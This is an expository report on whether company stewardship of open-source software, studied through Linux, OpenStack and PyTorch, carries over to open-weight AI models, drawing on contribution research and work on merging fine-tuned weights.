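# Whether company stewardship of open-source software carries over to open-weight AI models

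## Company-led software projects and open-weight releases

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, study, change and pass on. Companies do much of the work on the large projects. They employ the programmers, decide which changes to accept, respond to security reports and sometimes hand a project over to a non-profit foundation. This continuing responsibility is called stewardship. An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, even if its developer withholds everything else. Weights are the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. Companies that publish such models often describe the practice as open source in a new field. A business that builds on a published model needs to know how far that description holds, and so which benefits of well-run open-source software it can expect: that someone will fix faults, that the fixes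 will reach users, and that outsiders can get their own improvements accepted.

The usual precedent is Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers and, in the form of Android, most phones. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended one of the company's Llama releases by arguing that open models would overtake closed ones, as Linux had eventually overtaken many closed Unix systems. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) recounts that argument and disputes much of it. Zuckerberg made the case again in August 2026, when Meta announced a newer model, Muse Glimmer (Fortune, 2026).

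By then the analogy had become an industry position. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on Microsoft's website in July 2026, begins with the programmers of the 1980s who rejected tight corporate control of code, and presents open weights as the same choice. By Microsoft's count, more than 270 companies and organisations have signed it. The signatories wanted to head off restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which Washington was debating at the time (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). They ask policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and tools, and no premature restrictions. No signatory commits in the letter to maintaining a model after releasing it. The signatories also concede that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to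 trace or reverse, which is a problem for anyone who expects Linux-style maintenance.

The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was level with a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, while the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, made most of the largest and best open-weight models of 2026. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* names Nvidia and Thinking Machines as the rare exceptions.

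Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) draws on a developer survey in which 24% of 1,411 respondents named ongoing maintenance and updates as a challenge. Respondents named only computing costs (27%) and security, privacy or compliance concerns (26%) more often.

### How a change enters a software project

Suppose a chip maker wants Linux to run well on a new processor. One of its engineers copies the source code, edits it and sends the edit back as a proposal. Most projects call this a pull request; Linux developers send patches by e-mail. The proposal shows which lines it removes and adds, with a note explaining why. Other programmers read it, object, and ask for revisions. Automated tests build the software with the change and check that what worked before still works.

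A maintainer, someone with authority to accept or refuse changes to a project, then decides whether the change goes in. Linux has many maintainers, each responsible for one area of the code, and they pass accepted work up to Linus Torvalds, who merges it into the main version. A new numbered release follows every nine or ten weeks. Distributors such as Red Hat and Debian package the code, and users install the update, often without noticing. Security fixes go through the same process faster, and maintainers commonly apply them to older releases too, so that cautious users can get the fix without the other changes.

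Intel and AMD both maintain the parts of Linux that support their own hardware and regularly send changes upstream, meaning to the original project. Nobel and colleagues point out that other users benefit from this work for free. The companies also benefit, because an engineer who keeps a modification private must refit it to every new release, but once maintainers accept a change, it becomes part of the code everyone maintains. If a maintainer refuses a change, the engineer can fork the project, which means developing a separate copy. Maintainers know this, which limits how badly they can treat contributors.

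The process works mainly because a reviewer can read a change and see roughly what it affects, and because fixes made upstream have an established route to downstream users.

### Who decides, and who looks after the code

Open-source projects differ in who controls them. Google created the programming language Go, and Google's employees set its direction, though outsiders may propose changes. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, work for many often competing companies, so no employer can settle a question alone. Other projects have a foundation as their legal home. Meta developed PyTorch, the software that many laboratories use to train models, and in 2022 transferred it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared projects. In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), the Linux Foundation describes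 itself as a neutral home where competitors can work on infrastructure they all need.

These arrangements overlap. A foundation may own a project's name while employees of the founding company still review most of the changes, and Linux has both a supporting foundation and many corporate contributors. Companies also differ in what they contribute to a project and why, and researchers have sorted these patterns into named contribution models.

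A software licence doesn't show whether anyone maintains the code. In *License-only versus Stewarded Open Source*, Dries Buytaert, who created the web-publishing software Drupal, distinguishes licence-only projects from stewarded ones. In a licence-only project, the licence permits use and disclaims all liability, and nobody has promised updates, security responses or long-term support. A stewarded project can have the same licence, but it also has people who review contributions, fix bugs, manage releases and support old versions, and organisations that pay for this work. For Drupal, stewardship costs millions of dollars a year.

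The distinction between available and stewarded projects clarifies much of the argument over models. A developer who only publishes weights under a generous licence has made them available and broken no promise. Linux, however, is among the most thoroughly stewarded software projects. Citing it to defend a release relies on the reputation of stewarded projects, even though the release may only be available.

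### How a developer makes and releases an open-weight model

Training a language model usually begins with pre-training. The developer starts with a network whose billions of weights have arbitrary values and runs an enormous amount of text through it. At each step the network predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly. For a leading model this takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant.

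In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better, and on tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result. Further training of an already trained model is called fine-tuning, and a safety fine-tune is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or behave safely in other ways. It adjusts the model's weights, the same numbers that hold its knowledge of chemistry or French, so there is ordinarily no separate safety component that a user could update by itself. Some developers also publish a guard model, a second model that screens inputs or outputs, but whoever runs the system can leave it out.

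During training, the developer saves checkpoints, each a complete set of the model's weights at that moment. To release the model, the developer chooses a checkpoint and uploads it, usually to the hosting platform Hugging Face, with a licence, a description and enough code to run it. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model or making it available, while American developers have frequently taken a hundred days or more, if they published them at all.

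After that, other people fine-tune the model for a language or a trade, merge it with other models by combining their weights, compress it to fit on cheaper hardware, or convert it to another file format. Each result is called a derivative. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 170,000 derivatives, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Each derivative is a self-contained set of files, so if Alibaba publishes a better Qwen checkpoint, existing derivatives don't change until someone repeats the work on the new one.

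### Why weights are not source code

Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data, the full training code and settings for the training run. Mozilla's staff reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Some releases are more complete. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with weights, data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models between these and open-weight models because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data.

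Programmers write and edit a program as source code, which a compiler then turns into machine instructions that hardly anyone edits by hand. Weights resemble those instructions in that they are the output of a process and nobody wrote them line by line. They differ in that outsiders can usefully alter them by fine-tuning, though outsiders cannot work back from the weights to the training data. Nobel and colleagues describe training as a lossy compression of the data, and compare trying to reverse it to recovering a recipe from a finished cake.

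They base their main objections to the Linux analogy on this. They argue that pull requests have no equivalent for a model that is merely open-weight, because nobody can confidently propose an improvement without being able to predict its effect on the model's behaviour, which would require the training data. Real forks are not possible either. Apple could build the Darwin operating system on older open-source work because it had the source code, but an engineer outside Meta with only Llama 2's weights could not have produced Llama 3. Users who find a deep flaw may therefore end up asking the original developer to repair it, much as they would with a closed product.

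The argument combines two separate obstacles. The first is that companies withhold their data and code, which a company can change tomorrow by publishing them, as Ai2 does. The second is in the weights themselves. A reviewer can see the dozen lines that a software patch changes, but even a modest fine-tune may change a great many numbers whose individual meaning no reviewer can read. This would remain true if every document in the training set were public. Publication also wouldn't provide the computing power needed for retraining. Pressure on companies could fix the failures of stewardship that come from withholding, but those that come from the weights require a different method that nobody has invented yet.

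The claim about forks is also stronger than the evidence supports. The number of Qwen derivatives suggests that people have done a great deal with weights alone. Nobel and colleagues would call most of this work tinkering, since it leaves the original architecture and training in place. A count of derivatives cannot refute that view, but it does show that some sort of separate development is common. How far a copy must be able to diverge from its original to count as a fork is partly a matter of definition.

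A more limited version of the analogy is easier to defend. Open-source programmers say that with enough eyes on the code all bugs are shallow, and outsiders can likewise probe a published model, find failures and report them. Nobel and colleagues grant this but doubt that outsiders can diagnose and repair those failures as they can in software. Someone who finds a software bug can often trace its cause and propose the repair in the same message. An outsider who notices that a model overuses the word "delve" can measure the habit, but can only guess which part of the training data produced it.

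The Linux Foundation takes the more hopeful view that AI now needs transparent review, shared tools and coordinated handling of vulnerabilities. But the contributions it cites are mostly code. It praises Nvidia for its work on PyTorch and for publishing a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit. It describes an agent as a model, a surrounding program that lets the model observe and act, and guardrails that constrain the model. Maintainers can review and patch the surrounding program like any other software. Success there helps people who run agents, but it is weak evidence that the same practices work for model weights.

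### Six stewardship tasks

"Stewardship" is too broad to test as a whole, and a company may do one part of it well and another part not at all. It divides into six tasks, each with a familiar form in software and a possible counterpart for models.

| Task | In a software project | Counterpart for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Paying contributors | A company employs people to write, review and maintain shared code | A company pays people, inside or outside its own staff, to keep improving a published model |
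| Deciding on changes | Maintainers accept or refuse each proposal, usually in public | Someone decides what goes into the next checkpoint |
| Taking in outside work | A stranger's pull request becomes part of the next release | Outsiders' data, fine-tuning or merged weights become part of the developer's next checkpoint |
| Fixing faults and distributing fixes | Maintainers repair a bug, publish a new version, and users install it | The developer corrects the model and publishes a checkpoint, and people running the old one or its derivatives adopt it |
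| Setting terms | The company chooses the licence and the rules for contributors | The developer chooses the licence and any limits on use |
| Transferring control to a neutral body | A foundation receives the project's name and a say in its governance | A foundation receives the model and the means to train its successor |

Money affects all six. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo, saying that customers wanted control over their AI. RedMonk lists several other companies' commercial reasons for releasing models: Nvidia sells chips, IBM sells consulting, and Alibaba sells cloud services. Such reasons explain why a company would release a model better than they explain why it would keep repairing an old one once a newer model serves the same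 commercial purpose. The Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, notes that open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue, and warns that maintainers of widely used models may lack the resources to sustain them. Software projects have money trouble too, but a volunteer with a laptop can repair a program, while training a new version of a large model takes a cluster of expensive chips.

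A developer could repair a fault but fail to get the repair to users. Transferring control to a foundation is also harder if the company hands over only weights. A software repository contains what other programmers need to carry on. A foundation that received only weights would own a working model, but it would still need data, training code and a great deal of computing power to make the next one.

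## Studies of company contributions in software repositories

Open-source projects keep a public history of accepted changes, called commits, that shows who made each one, when, and which lines it altered. Researchers use commits to study what companies do in shared projects, which may differ from what they announce. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software*, reviewed this research up to March 2023. They searched three databases, followed up citations and authors, and kept 92 of the 207 papers they retrieved. Fifty-eight of the 92 are case studies, so there is detailed evidence on a few projects but little on the rest.

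The review covers why companies take part, how they contribute, and what effect they have. Their motives are mostly economic. When several companies work on one program, each can spend less than it would on a closed product, while the program receives more investment in total. Companies also want better software and want to learn early what users need, and they recruit programmers whose work they can inspect in the commit history.

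Companies also contribute to build a reputation, partly because it brings influence. *Rules of Engagement* (Guizani, Castro-Guzman and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 people at 17 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Red Hat. Interviewees at large companies said that contributing earned a community's trust, which let the company help shape software it depended on. One interviewee asked the researchers to write that companies "aspire" to join a project's leadership, because the community has to vote them in. The prospect of influence can therefore motivate companies only in projects that let outsiders earn a say.

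Li and colleagues found 13 papers on how companies contribute, and most of them sort companies by how they make money from a project. Some companies give away a basic version and sell a fuller one. The free version must be good enough to attract users but incomplete enough that some of them will pay, so these companies put most of their work into the paid version. A developer that publishes one model and sells access to a better one faces much the same choice about how good to make the free one.

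### Tracing OpenStack's commits to companies

The most detailed classification comes from OpenStack, a collection of programs for running cloud computing services. NASA and the web-hosting company Rackspace started it in 2010, and Rackspace handed the leadership to a foundation in 2012. OpenStack consists of hundreds of projects, each with its own repository, which stores the project's code and history. Researchers can therefore compare projects with different mixes of companies but the same rules and release schedule.

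Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Companies' Participation in OSS Development*, analysed the commits behind OpenStack's first 14 releases, up to January 2017. They discarded 92,829 of the 455,825 commits because automated accounts had made them. Connecting the rest to companies was harder, because a commit records a name and an e-mail address but no employer, and many programmers use several of each. The researchers trained a program to recognise when two identities belonged to the same person by comparing their names, the files they had edited, their time zones and the wording of their commit messages.

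They then looked up each person's employers, with dates, in the profiles on OpenStack's website, and used e-mail domains as further evidence. Dates matter because programmers change jobs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used the same method in *How Do Companies Collaborate in Open Source Ecosystems?* and give the example of Monty Taylor, who worked on OpenStack for Rackspace, HP, IBM and Red Hat in turn. Each of Taylor's commits counts towards Taylor's employer at the time.

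The 2019 team wrote to 400 developers to check the results. Forty-five replied, and three of them corrected the employer listed for them, which gives an accuracy of about 93%. Errors remain because an employee who commits from a personal address can look like a volunteer, and weekend contributions from a work address can look like company work.

Companies supplied roughly 80% of the developers and 90% of the commits in a typical release. Volunteers' share of commits fell from 18% to 7% over the period. About a tenth of the companies made 80% of the commits.

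This makes OpenStack an unusually corporate project. Zhang and colleagues note that volunteers appear to drive most projects on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, so findings from OpenStack may not apply to them. But a corporate project is the better precedent for open-weight models, because companies make nearly all the leading ones.

### Eight contribution models

The 2019 team next studied what companies wanted from OpenStack. They took the 124 companies with the most commits, which together made about 90% of all commits. They searched the web for each company's name together with "OpenStack", read the first 20 results, and collected the company's entries in OpenStack's marketplace. Two researchers independently labelled the business purposes they found, then settled their disagreements. They identified eight purposes, and the team treats companies that share a purpose as following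 one contribution model.

The table shows these models. The shares are for the 14th release and come from *Commercial Participation in OpenStack* (Zhang, He and Zhou, 2022). The last column comes from the 2019 study, and some of the examples come from the 2020 study.

| Contribution model | What the company wants | Share of companies | Example | Where this group contributes most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
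| Full-solution oriented | To sell complete cloud services built on OpenStack | 25% | Rackspace | Computing |
| Usage oriented | To run OpenStack in its own operations | 23% | Walmart | Deployment tools |
| Self-business oriented | To make its existing products work with OpenStack | 19% | Nokia | Networking |
| Specific sub-solution oriented | To sell a product based on one or two OpenStack projects | 10% | Tesora, a database company | Storage |
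| Specific-services oriented | To sell consulting, training or similar help | 9% | OneCloud | Documentation |
| Research oriented | To study the technology | 7% | Universities | Tools that coordinate services |
| Development-infrastructure vendor | To maintain tools that OpenStack's programmers use | 4% | Google, with the code-review tool Gerrit | Development infrastructure |
| Community oriented | To support the project, with no product to sell | 3% | Linux Foundation | Development infrastructure |

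The researchers measured companies' contributions separately from their purposes, in three ways. Intensity is a company's share of all commits, or of all developers, in a release. Extent is the share of OpenStack's projects that the company worked on. Focus is the type of project that received most of its commits. Full-solution companies, which sold OpenStack itself, did the most work and covered the most projects. The median one made 0.35% of the commits in a release and worked on 7.3% of the projects, compared with 0.11% and 3% for the median user.

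Other companies contributed mainly where they had interests of their own. In OpenStack's 14th release, Tesora made about 94% of its commits to the database project. About 95% of Google's commits went to Gerrit. A Nokia developer told the researchers that the company contributed to networking because it wanted to integrate its own business there.

The eight groups are partly a matter of interpretation. When a program clustered the companies by their contributions alone, it largely reproduced five of the groups but blurred the other three: full-solution companies, community organisations and infrastructure vendors. The researchers also asked the companies whether they had been classified correctly, and none of the sixteen that replied disagreed.

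Cloud companies, chip makers and consultancies have similar purposes in working with open-source software and open-weight models, but their contributions are harder to carry over. A chip maker can still improve the software that runs a model, but users are in a worse position. Zhang and colleagues found that the most common pattern of work in OpenStack was repair, in which about 95% of a company's commits fixed defects. Such a company typically finds a bug, fixes it and sends the fix back. A company that finds a fault in a model can usually repair only its own copy. Usage-oriented participation, the second most common type in OpenStack, therefore carries over least well to open-weight models.

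### How companies work together

Two companies that commit to the same project may have a contract with each other, or may never have spoken. The 2020 study tried to separate these cases in OpenStack's 14th release, which had the most participating companies. The researchers drew a network connecting every company to the projects it had worked on, and weighted each link by the number of commits. A program then divided the network into 32 clusters of closely linked companies and projects. In 14 clusters, most of the projects were plug-ins or drivers, small programs that connect a company's own product to OpenStack. Eight clusters centred on deployment tools, and three large ones formed around IBM, Huawei and Fujitsu.

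Zhang and colleagues describe three patterns of work within these clusters, including intentional collaboration, in which companies work together because they already do business. Walmart used Rackspace's version of OpenStack, and 150 of Walmart's 156 commits went to a deployment tool that Rackspace dominated. Cisco entrusted OneCloud with consulting and training for its OpenStack products, and all of OneCloud's commits went to Cisco's networking project.

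Companies can collaborate passively, without an agreement. Intel and IBM both offered computing services based on OpenStack, so both improved Nova, its main computing project, and each benefited from the other's work without having to coordinate.

Some companies worked in isolation. Citrix alone developed a plug-in for deploying OpenStack on its own server software. Linbit, a storage company, founded a project for its own product and remained the only contributor through six further releases. Zhang and colleagues write that such projects appear to serve only as "an open code archive". An open-weight model that only its developer updates is in a similar position, because anyone can use it but the developer does all the work.

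The evidence is weaker for passive collaboration than for the other two patterns. The researchers examined 217 pairs of companies and found public signs of a deliberate arrangement for only 16. They labelled a pair passive when they found no such sign, so they would have included any pairs with private agreements.

They also found that companies with more collaborators made more commits per developer, and they suggest that collaboration helps companies get more done. Their regression explains only 19% of the variation. The study counts any two companies on the same project as collaborators, so a company whose developers are very active will tend to work on more projects and have more collaborators. The link could therefore arise even if collaboration didn't help companies get more done.

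### Varied companies and volunteers

Volunteers made only a small part of OpenStack, but there were more of them in projects where companies had varied reasons for taking part. Zhang and colleagues measured this variety with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread across categories. If *p*ₘ is the share of a project's commits that comes from companies following contribution model *m*, the entropy is

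H = −Σ *p*ₘ log₂ *p*ₘ

H is 0 when all the commits come from one contribution model, 1 when two models contribute equally, and 2 when four do.

The researchers then tested whether H predicted the number of volunteers, controlling for a project's size, activity, type and release. They treated each project in each release as one observation, for a total of 1,553. An increase of 1 in H was associated with about 27% more volunteers.

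In practice, this often means less than one extra person. The median observation had two volunteers, and 591 had exactly one. None had zero, so the analysis cannot show what attracts the first volunteer to a project. Cause and effect are also unclear. Volunteers may prefer projects where no single commercial interest prevails, as the researchers suggest, but a useful project could also attract both volunteers and a variety of companies. The researchers asked 30 senior developers about this. Only four answered, and all four thought that variety helped.

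### Dominance and withdrawal

However, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University estimate that one company may do most of the development in about 70% of the projects in each OpenStack version. In *A Questionnaire about the Impact of Company's Domination on FLOSS Community*, they describe domination as the largest corporate contributor's share of commits or staff. They suggest that a community consider stepping in once that share passes 50%, a threshold they chose from experience.

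*Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (2022) uses a measure of dominance from economics and reports domination in over 73% of OpenStack's repositories. In any one version, about a quarter of the companies dominated at least one repository. Domination took five forms: early incubation, full-time hosting, growing domination, occasional domination and last remaining. Dominated projects were less likely to survive.

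The link between these forms and survival is hard to interpret, as their names suggest. A young project often depends on its founder without being in trouble. A company can also come to dominate because everyone else has left, in which case its dominance is a symptom of decline. But domination can also do harm. In a survey of OpenStack developers, 18 of 34 respondents believed that domination was associated with fewer other companies taking part. One wrote that smaller participants worry about being "free labor to the main sponsor of the project".

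Domination by one company also has advantages. Earlier work cited in the 2020 study linked it to more productive contributors and better bug reports. Another study found that projects with heavy company involvement had fewer newcomers but retained existing developers better. A single company can keep experienced staff on a project for years, which works well as long as the company stays interested.

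Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the companies that joined OpenStack in a given version later withdrew. A developer at one of them, Aeode, explained that the company's attempt to build a public cloud had failed. The number of contributing companies fell from 222 in the 14th version to 86 in the 24th. The researchers think technical reasons played a part, but that companies pursuing their own goals may also have contributed.

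A project can stop when its dominant company leaves. Rackspace launched a networking project called Quark in OpenStack's seventh version and withdrew from it in the fifteenth, and Quark has been inactive since. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) explains why losing a company can be worse than losing individuals. Individuals tend to leave gradually, but a company can remove its whole team at once, leaving the remaining contributors with far more work and code they may not know well. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) also lists dependence on a single dominant company among the risks to a project's survival.

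Quark's source code was public, so any other company was free to continue it, but none did. A company that wanted to continue an abandoned open-weight model would usually have less to work with. Having many users therefore gives a model little protection against losing the one company that can make its next version.

### Influence outside the commit record

Commits show who wrote the code but are a poor guide to who decided what to write. In 2019 Simon Butler and colleagues published a study of eight community projects, which companies contribute to but do not control. Wilson (2022) reviews the study in *Company Contributions to Open Source*. From interviews and public records, the researchers found that companies also gain influence by hiring a project's core developers, giving money and taking seats on steering committees, so a company could make few commits and still have a strong influence.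 Much of this does not show in public sources.

The researchers also found that a company's involvement depends on how it uses the software. Some companies sell their skill at installing a program that needs little alteration. Others run services for customers whose demands keep changing, so they have more reason to pay for continuing development.

Commit counts also leave out work that never returns to the original project. *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, by OpenStack's foundation (now called OpenInfra), describes how the software fragmented through well-meant extensions whose makers did not reconnect them upstream, and rarely through forks or open conflict. Changes made in derivatives of open-weight models normally don't return to the original model either.

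Joel West and Siobhán O'Mahony, who studied communities founded by companies, distinguished two kinds of openness. Transparency lets outsiders see the code and follow the work, while access lets them influence what happens next. A company can offer transparency without access. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2005 paper by West and O'Mahony that compares a project under complete company control to proprietary development "within a glass house". Most open-weight releases offer less than that, because outsiders cannot follow the development work either.

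### AI software with a single host

The study of this kind most closely related to AI is also by Osborne and colleagues. They examined Meta's PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers, each of which belonged to a single company. PyTorch and TensorFlow are rival tools for training models, and people use Transformers to download, run and fine-tune them. The commit records end in September 2022, when Meta moved PyTorch to a foundation.

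| Project | Host company | Host's share of company commits | Host's share of companies' lines of code | People who made half of the commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Meta | 84% | 84% | 43 |
| TensorFlow | Google | 85% | 34% | 78 |
| Transformers | Hugging Face | 91% | 94% | 5 |

The hosts clearly dominated, but Google's share of TensorFlow depends heavily on whether researchers count commits or lines of code. Google made 85% of the commits but only 34% of the lines, while Nvidia made 3% of the commits and 15% of the lines. Neither count measures importance, because a one-line repair can matter more than a thousand lines of routine code. The OpenStack studies have the same weakness because they rely mainly on commits.

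Commit counts can also make a project look more independent than it is. PyTorch's second-largest contributor was Quansight, a consultancy with 5% of the commits, and Meta was paying it for the work. One of its developers said an observer would probably have taken the Quansight and Meta staff for a single team.

Outside companies contributed to PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers. In PyTorch and TensorFlow, many of them edited the same files, and chip makers such as Nvidia, Intel and AMD were especially active. In Transformers, most of the connections between companies ran through Hugging Face. If a popular training tool ran badly on one company's chips, customers would buy another's, so the chip makers had a clear motive to contribute.

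Some important discussions took place in private. An engineer who had worked on PyTorch for an outside company described meetings with Meta every two weeks to exchange plans for upcoming releases. The same engineer found it hard to contribute to chip makers' proposals that referred to confidential information, since there were things "you will just not know as an outsider". A TensorFlow contributor said that Google planned much of its work internally and that outsiders could not see the overall roadmap. These accounts come from only ten interviews, after 350 invitations, and just two of the ten people had worked on Transformers.

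In one of the private arrangements, which concerned models directly, Hugging Face worked with Meta, Stability AI and other model developers so that Transformers could run their new models on the day of release. The companies cooperated closely on code for these open-weight models, but the developer of each model had already finished its weights.

PyTorch's move to a foundation is also a test of whether companies contribute more once the host gives up control. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) distinguishes access rights, which let others use a technology, from control rights, which let someone govern it. Meta had granted access from the start but gave up sole control only with the move. According to Osborne and colleagues, Yue and Nagle found no significant net increase in contributions afterwards. Chip makers contributed more and Meta contributed less.

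*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that PyTorch kept its existing technical governance, so the change may have been too limited to have a larger effect. Even so, the result is evidence against the hope that handing over a project will by itself bring in more work. In PyTorch, the handover shifted work towards companies that already had a commercial reason to do it and had code they could readily change. An open-weight licence grants only access rights, so other companies have less reason to contribute than PyTorch's users had, and no comparable way to do so.

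## Theory and prototypes for merging outside changes into a model

When two programmers edit different parts of a program, version-control software can usually combine their work automatically. Git, the most widely used system, compares both edited copies with the last version they shared. It keeps every change that only one programmer made, and a person has to choose only where both changed the same lines. A clean merge can still break the program because edits in different files may interact, but reviewers and automated tests often catch such problems.

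Merging weights starts from a similar comparison. Let θ stand for all of a model's weights, written as one long list of numbers. A contributor who fine-tunes a base model has produced the difference

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

which researchers call a task vector. To merge several contributions, a maintainer adds the differences to the base, each with a multiplier λ:

θ_new = θ_base + Σ λᵢ τᵢ

If there are n contributions and every λ is 1/n, the result is the plain average of the fine-tuned models. The contributors must all start from the same base model, because the weight at a given position can have a different function in models with separate origins.

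A model with only two weights can show how merging two correct changes produces a wrong result. Suppose the model outputs the product of its weights, which start at (1, 1), so the output is 1. Everyone agrees that it should be 2. One contributor doubles the first weight to get (2, 1), another doubles the second to get (1, 2), and each copy correctly outputs 2. The differences from the base are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding both to the base gives (2, 2), which outputs 4. Averaging the two copies gives (1.5, 1.5), which outputs 2.25. Multiplying both differences by about 0.414 before adding them would give 2, but a maintainer could find that multiplier only by knowing the right answer and testing for it.

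The contributors changed different weights, so Git would report no conflict here. But the changes conflict in their combined effect, and a language model passes every input through many layers of weights.

Comparing weights is a poor way to predict whether a merge will fail in real models too. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) tried four measures of disagreement between contributions, such as how often two of them push the same weight in opposite directions. These measures hardly correlated with merge failure. The distance between the models' internal representations, the values they compute on the way to an answer, was a much better predictor. If two specialist models represent their tasks very differently, no single merged model can stay close to both, and the researchers derive a minimum error that grows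 with the square of the distance. A maintainer can measure that distance only by running the models, so reading the proposed change is not enough.

### Adapters as small contributions

A full fine-tune of a large model is as big as the model. A low-rank adapter is much smaller. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

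W_new = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. In a rank-16 adapter, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. The adapter can stay in its own file, and users can choose whether to load it.

An adapter resembles a software patch in size and portability, but it is no easier to review than other weight changes, because the product BA generally alters every number in the matrix. When two adapters are loaded together, their changes also add up like any other weight differences. Cao and colleagues drew 64 adapters for the model Mistral-7B from a public collection and merged them in 25 random groups of eight. In two-thirds of the groups, the merged model scored more than 30% below the specialist on the worst-affected task. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original models. These losses are relative to the specialists,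 so a merged model could still have beaten the base on some tasks, and a careful maintainer wouldn't choose contributions at random. Even so, a contribution's small size clearly doesn't make it safe to combine with others.

### Raffel's proposal and Git-Theta

The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel argued for community-built models in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, published in Communications of the ACM. He complained that developers never update pretrained models and that people use them as they are until a better one appears. If the programming language Python had been frozen at its first release, it would lack Unicode text, sets and thousands of bug fixes that outsiders later supplied.

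Raffel wanted four things that software projects already have: small updates, a way to merge them, tests for proposed changes, and meaningful version numbers. A model's version number could mark a patch release, for example, which would alter only some of the weights and guarantee no significant loss on the tasks the model supports. Raffel found testing the hardest to apply to models. A program's tests check whether it still behaves as intended, but a model's maintainers must decide whether the changed model is acceptable for many uses, which may mean fine-tuning and scoring it on dozens of tasks for every proposal.

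Raffel and colleagues then built a prototype, *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023), which extends Git to handle checkpoints. Existing tools treated a checkpoint as one file, so changing a single weight meant storing the whole model again. Git-Theta divides a checkpoint into its separate matrices and other groups of weights, and stores only the groups that changed. When two branches have changed the same group, the user can keep either version, discard both changes, or average them.

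The team tried this on T0 3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights. They trained an adapter, fine-tuned two copies of the model on different datasets, and merged the copies by averaging. Saving the adapter took 0.27 gigabytes, compared with 11.4 for another full copy, but each full fine-tune still took more than 10. The merge raised the model's score on one of the two datasets. However, both datasets test whether one sentence follows from another, so this was an easy case for merging.

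Git-Theta solved much of the storage problem but little of the review problem. When it compares two versions of a model, it lists which groups of weights someone added, removed or modified, which is like listing the edited files in a codebase without showing the edits. Kandpal and colleagues also concede that no one can fully check whether a small numerical change alters a model's behaviour, since in the worst case that would require running the model on every kind of input it might receive.

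### Repeated merging in ColD Fusion

A software contributor normally starts from the latest version of a project. Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues (2022), in *ColD Fusion*, built the same habit into merging. In each round, every contributor downloads the current shared model, fine-tunes it on private data and uploads the result. A central repository averages the uploads, and the average becomes the next round's starting point:

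θ_(i+1) = (1/n) Σ θ_i,c

Here θ_i,c is contributor *c*'s fine-tuned copy in round *i*, and *n* is the number of contributors. The repository does no training, and nobody shares data.

The researchers started with RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, and simulated eight contributors per round for 30 rounds. As a starting point for fine-tuning on each of 35 datasets, the merged model beat the original by up to 2.33 percentage points on average. Merging only once gained 0.92 points, and conventional training on the pooled datasets gained 1.62. Repeated merging probably helps because contributors return to a common model before their versions drift far apart, and because later rounds can correct earlier mistakes. The gains were also fairly even, with the merged model doing better on 75% of the datasets and losing only 1.73 points on the worst one.

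ColD Fusion is the best evidence that something like ordinary open-source development could work on weights, but the evidence is limited. The contributors were simulated, and the tasks were mostly classifying short English texts. The researchers were testing a starting point for further training, whereas someone who downloads a chat model expects it to work immediately. The method also needs contributors to keep returning to the shared version, but most people who fine-tune a model work from the published checkpoint and then stop.

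### Which contributions merge well

The optimistic case for merging is that it works better as models get larger. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav, Vu and colleagues ran 384 merging experiments with Google's PaLM 2, at four sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion weights. They fine-tuned specialist models on eight kinds of task, such as summarising and sentiment analysis, and merged two to eight at a time. Larger models merged better, and so did specialists built on a model that could already follow instructions. When eight large specialists of this kind were merged, the result often did better on unfamiliar tasks than a model trained on all eight tasks together. The choice of merging method made little difference at the largest size.

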